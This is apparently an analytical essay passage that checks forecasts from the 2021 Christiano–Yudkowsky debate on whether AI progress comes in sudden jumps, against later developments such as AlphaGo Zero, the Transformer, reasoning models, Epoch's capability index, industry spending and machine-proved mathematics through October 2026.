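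Christiano thought it consistent to expect technologies to improve gradually and people to differ greatly, because both have happened in the past. Shulman explained more fully that economists' and psychologists' data on abilities, incomes and company sizes show thin upper tails. Jobs was an extreme case from such a tail, and combinations of talents are rarer still. If one person in a thousand has enough of each of three unrelated talents, only one in a billion has all three, or about eight people alive. Large companies magnify the difference because a good decision is worth more in a bigger firm.

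Yudkowsky suspected that gradualists decide after the event where gradualism applies. He compared this to claiming that a coin always lands heads on "Heady" occasions, which are identified partly by checking how the coin landed. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Shulman's method, because the data on incomes and abilities existed before anyone asked about Jobs. But his method also implies that large gaps at the top are normal in some fields, so gradualists need data about a particular field before they can rule out a large gap there.

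Karnofsky made the same kind of complaint against Yudkowsky and Bensinger. If he gave their sort of jump a probability above 5% because it depended on unknown facts about the physical world, he did not see how to avoid doing the same for many start-ups that promised to revolutionize their industries. Their stories also sounded plausible and depended on facts about some physical domain. Peter Thiel had been a very successful investor, but Karnofsky did not think any of the companies Thiel had backed to transform the physical world had come close to its original vision. If 100 such companies each had an independent 5% chance of success, about five should succeed, and the chance that all would fail is 0.6%. A long run of failures is therefore good evidence that such stories deserve a probability below 5%.

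Bensinger had already argued that AGI deserves to be taken more seriously than a coffee start-up that aims to take over the world, because general intelligence has done so once, in humans, and no beverage has. This supports the claim that AI might take over the world, but Karnofsky said he already had good reasons to treat AI as a special case there. He doubted that there would be a sudden jump, and the human precedent is harder to interpret on that question.

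Soares said that neither side could use the other's model without getting bad predictions, about Steve Jobs in one case and start-ups in the other. Christiano preferred to return to machine learning itself, the narrow class with plenty of data. He expected progress there to keep getting less jumpy as the field grew, and he said the outcome could change his mind about which forecasting methods work better.

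## Jumps within AI research, before and after 2021

Machine learning is the reference class closest to advanced AI, and by 2021 it had produced several advances that surprised specialists. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how large those advances were, but they named some developments that would favor one of their views over the other. Five years of progress have since tested several of these. AI has attracted enormous investment, as Christiano expected, but it became good at mathematics sooner than he thought likely.

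### Images, Go and proteins

Neither of the AI trends in AI Impacts' survey reached the ten-year threshold, and even AlexNet, which changed the direction of the field, fell well short of it. The image-recognition contest it won in 2012 had begun only two years earlier. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4% in 2012. At the 2010–2011 rate, that last drop would have taken almost four years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend.

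Go caused more disagreement. In the log by Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano described AlphaGo as what happens when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers, and put the jump at "a few years". He worked out the numbers a week later, in the log of 20 and 21 September by Christiano and colleagues. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version that learned only by playing itself, about 3,200 points above a leading program of 2012. The survey's formula then gives:

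3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead of trend

Christiano subtracted at least two years because DeepMind used more hardware during play, and a little more because self-play tends to exaggerate a program's rating. That left seven to nine years, up from his estimate of about five or six at the start of the conversation, and he later changed his best guess to ten. By the survey's standard, AlphaGo Zero is on the border of a moderate discontinuity.

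Yudkowsky suspected that people had looked for a measure on which AlphaGo seemed predictable. Christiano replied that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo's victories, and that an earlier paper on neural networks for Go had made AlphaGo easy to predict. But Yudkowsky recalled that skilled forecasters had given it only a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol, and that nobody in the field had announced a year beforehand that programs would soon overtake professionals. Both men may be right. A curve of Go strength against research effort could well be smooth, but an outsider in 2015 could not have used it to predict AlphaGo without knowing how much DeepMind was about to spend.

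AlphaFold 2 is harder for Christiano to explain. In the hardest category of CASP, a biennial contest in predicting protein shapes, the best median score had stayed at or below about 40 out of 100 for a decade. AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 raised it to 87 in 2020. As with the Eiffel Tower, the earlier trend was so flat that the jump, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, would be enormous and not very informative.

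In the late September log by Christiano and colleagues, Christiano conceded that protein folding was a point against his view, but not a weighty one. He expected big gains wherever a newcomer is large compared with everyone who has tried before, and he predicted that DeepMind's team would turn out to be large by that standard. Yudkowsky guessed that it had about 20 deep-learning researchers, against one to three in earlier efforts. He thought the small teams could not have come close even with a thousand times the computing power, because they would not have thought of DeepMind's methods. The AlphaFold 2 paper lists 34 authors, so Christiano was right about the size of the team, but this does not settle whether its size explains the gain.

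### The fourfold forecast

On 24 September Christiano gave a more testable version of his view. He said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on the computing power used to train a model. This threshold was also shrinking as the field grew. He meant an innovation that takes little work to find compared with the work already put into the problem. If such an innovation lets a developer match the previous best result with a tenth of the computing power, that tenfold gain counts against his forecast.

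The Transformer had already far exceeded this limit. Christiano read the original paper as showing gains of about 100 times for English to German translation and 10 times for English to French. He admitted that the larger figure still surprised him and counted it as evidence against his view. But he expected such gains to shrink. He roughly guessed that the largest gains in translation were already below 10 times by 2021, and that the largest would be below 2 times for the tasks through which AI transforms the world. Yudkowsky expected more wins as big as the Transformer.

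Yudkowsky also advised having someone check the translation figures, and they do depend heavily on the comparison. The table uses the estimates that Vaswani and colleagues (2017) gave in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer:

| Task | System | Translation score | Training compute, in billion billion calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Best earlier single model | 26.0 | 20 |
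| English to German | Best earlier combination of models | 26.4 | 77 |
| English to German | Smaller Transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 |
| English to French | Best earlier single model | 40.6 | 120 |
| English to French | Best earlier combination of models | 41.3 | 1,200 |
| English to French | Larger Transformer | 41.8 | 23 |

The Transformer used 6 or 23 times less compute for German, and 5 or 52 times less for French, depending on which rival model it is compared with. It also scored higher, so matching the old results would have taken even less compute. Christiano's figures of 100 and 10 are therefore very rough, but all of these ratios are above four.

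Another test came within weeks, when an academic group's AI system, EfficientZero, learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play. It scored almost three times as high as the previous best system with the same amount of practice. In a logged discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". The difference in scores does not measure how much more practice an older system would need to catch up, which the independent researcher Gwern Branwen estimated at about four times as much.

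Christiano thought the two previous years had brought roughly fourfold and twofold gains, so another fourfold gain was close to normal. He added that few people had worked on the problem, and that combining two published methods would already have beaten the record. DeepMind turned out to have a very similar result. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was the standard speed of software progress, and told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point", meaning credit for having given the outcome a higher probability.

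Yudkowsky's view did not depend on large gains in efficiency, though. In his revised story of how the world might end, the crucial advance lets an AI keep learning while in use, which had not worked at all before. The advance looks like an improvement of only 20%, so anyone counting fourfold gains would miss it.

### An advantage that grew with scale

Later research suggests that the Transformer mattered more than anyone could have measured when it appeared. In 2021 Christiano cited a graph showing an older design, the LSTM, trailing the Transformer by only about a factor of three in language modelling. Yudkowsky was sceptical and wanted to know what happened at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute.

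Suppose, for example, that a new design is three times as efficient as the old one in small models, and that its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. After six such increases, it would be 192 times as efficient (3 × 2⁶).

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations one by one in small models, they could account for less than a factor of ten, and other published results suggested less than another factor of ten. Once they allowed for the effect of scale, they could account for a factor of about 6,930, mostly due to the change from LSTMs to Transformers.

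This supports Yudkowsky on where the progress came from. Shulman's averaging argument also does not cover this case, in which one idea outweighs all the others combined. Yudkowsky had asked Christiano whether a big win would still count if its first demonstration worked only slightly better and it became worth four or ten times as much a couple of years later. The findings also support Christiano on what people saw at the time. Most of the Transformer's advantage emerged over several years, as developers built larger models, and everyone had time to adopt it.

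The calculation relies on extrapolating from small models to far larger ones. Most of the period also predates Christiano's forecast, so the study provides little evidence on whether fourfold ideas have become rarer since.

### Reasoning models

The best candidate for a jump since 2021 is the reasoning model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong school mathematicians, and the full version of o1 solved 74%. Enlarging a model of the older kind helped much less. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said GPT-4.5 had roughly ten times GPT-4's training compute, but it solved about 37% of the problems.

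On this test the new training was evidently worth more than a factor of ten, well over Christiano's factor of four. Part of the gain comes from using more compute on each answer, and reasoning models improved most in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. But the method was cheap once people knew it. The Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched o1 in January 2025 with its R1 model, and later reported that R1's reasoning training cost about $294,000, on top of around $6 million for the model it started from. Those figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, but they are still hard to reconcile with the idea that a crowded field leaves no large, cheap gains to find.

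DeepSeek's success also means OpenAI's lead lasted only about four months, the kind of competition Christiano expected. Another of his predictions has held up well too. In 2021 he thought GPT-3 didn't really understand what was going on, and that larger models, perhaps with a different training objective, would be enough to fix this. Yudkowsky thought it would take a big architectural innovation. Companies no longer publish their designs in full, but as far as outsiders know, the leading models are still recognizably Transformers.

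### Half a year on a fast-moving index

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. When o1-preview appeared, it beat a twelve-week-old record by 5.9 points. The record had been rising by about 8 points a year, so the survey's formula gives:

5.9 ÷ 8 − 12 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.5 years ahead of trend

An error of two points in the gain would change the answer to about a quarter or three-quarters of a year. These figures are all far below the survey's ten-year threshold, which would require a gain of more than 80 points at once. By Epoch's figures, the record rose by about 41 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If OpenAI had released Astra the day after GPT-4, it would have been about five years ahead of trend, which is too little to qualify as even a moderate discontinuity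 in the survey.

Half a year can still matter a great deal in AI. It can decide which developer is ahead, because the leading ones are often only months apart. It could also be much of the time governments have to react if AI starts to speed up its own development.

Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, estimates that the best score on the index grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A jump creates a lead over the old trend that stays the same if growth then returns to its former rate, whereas a faster trend keeps widening the lead. At 15 points a year instead of 8, AI gains almost a year on the old trend every year, even if no single release is surprising. By September 2026 the best score was about 13 points higher than it would have been if it had grown at the old rate since GPT-4, a lead of more than a year and a half.

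A faster trend fits Christiano's view more easily than a break does, since he expected growth to accelerate. But one new idea may have caused much of the speedup, because the speedup began around the time of the first reasoning models. The pace has held fairly steady since. A later Epoch estimate, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024.

### Products and money

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about Codex from the start. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, while Christiano called the first version almost useless and expected steady improvement. Christiano's forecast allowed Codex an income of at most $320 million a year after five years, which it would have reached by starting at $10 million a year and doubling annually.

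OpenAI withdrew the original Codex models in 2023, so nobody can check the forecast exactly as worded. But Microsoft reported 1.3 million paying subscribers in early 2024 for GitHub Copilot, the programming assistant that first ran on Codex. At $100 a year, the price of the cheapest plan, that comes to about $130 million, and Christiano had forecast at most $80 million by then. In February 2026 Anthropic put the annualized revenue of its own coding tool, Claude Code, at more than $2.5 billion. Christiano's number was far too low, but he was right that coding assistants would become valuable by improving from year to year. Yudkowsky had allowed for anything from stagnation to a massive leap, so the result is little evidence for or against his view.

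Christiano did better with some casual forecasts for 2024 in the same log as the argument over EfficientZero. He expected real-time text translation about as good as a fairly skilled bilingual person could type, and language models could do roughly that by then. He guessed it would cost one cent per word, but GPT-4o cost around a thousandth of a cent. He also gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of achieving full self-driving by 2024, which it did not do.

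Yudkowsky said the world would start to look a little more like Christiano's view of it if spending on a single AGI project passed $50 billion. Spending of $10 trillion would be much stronger evidence, since he guessed that Christiano's view predicted it about 20 times as strongly as his own. Christiano said that slow growth of the AI industry would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

The industry has grown quickly. According to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Much of this pays for data centres that serve customers as well as train models, and no company has announced spending $50 billion on training one model. So Yudkowsky's first sign has appeared only if one counts a whole company's building programme as a single project.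 Christiano had also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. The 77% rise in capital spending is much smaller than that tenfold increase.

### Mathematics

In September 2021 Cotra suggested betting on MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems on which language models then scored about 7%. Yudkowsky hesitated because he expected some trends to break upwards but could not say which. The trend on MATH did break upwards. Forecasters commissioned by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt had expected scores of about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025, but Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, about three years early. Google made Minerva by further training a large language model on mathematical text, with no new architecture, so ordinary methods were enough to produce the surprise.

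Christiano and Yudkowsky had mentioned the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, as another possible bet, and they later stated odds. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance of an AI being able to win gold by 2025 below 8%, and recorded that Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems within the time limit, enough for gold. The Olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's answers, and former medallists marked OpenAI's. The two men had taken their conditions from an existing challenge that required formal, computer-checkable proofs, whereas these models wrote ordinary prose. The results might not strictly meet those conditions, but Yudkowsky clearly made the better forecast.

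He had given the result about twice the probability that Christiano had, so it favors his view by roughly 2 to 1. Christiano had written in advance that the result might raise his own probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, an update of about the same strength.

Yudkowsky's other mathematical sign was a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem connected with prime numbers. He suggested that a proof before AI had much effect on economic growth would fit his view better than Christiano's. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a proof would come before sustained world growth of 7% a year. The next day he said this would not be that surprising, because he did not know where formal mathematics ranked among the useful things AI could do. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at 40% if the end was about five years away, and 65% if it was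 further off.

By 7 October 2026 nobody had announced a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the world economy was still growing at around 3% a year. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). The same model was behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The manuscripts include a claimed result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the hypothesis, and a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians have had almost no time to examine any of them, so the major results remain unverified. If they hold up, important machine proofs will have come well before fast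 economic growth. Yudkowsky associated that order with his own view, though Christiano had said in 2021 that it would not surprise him much.
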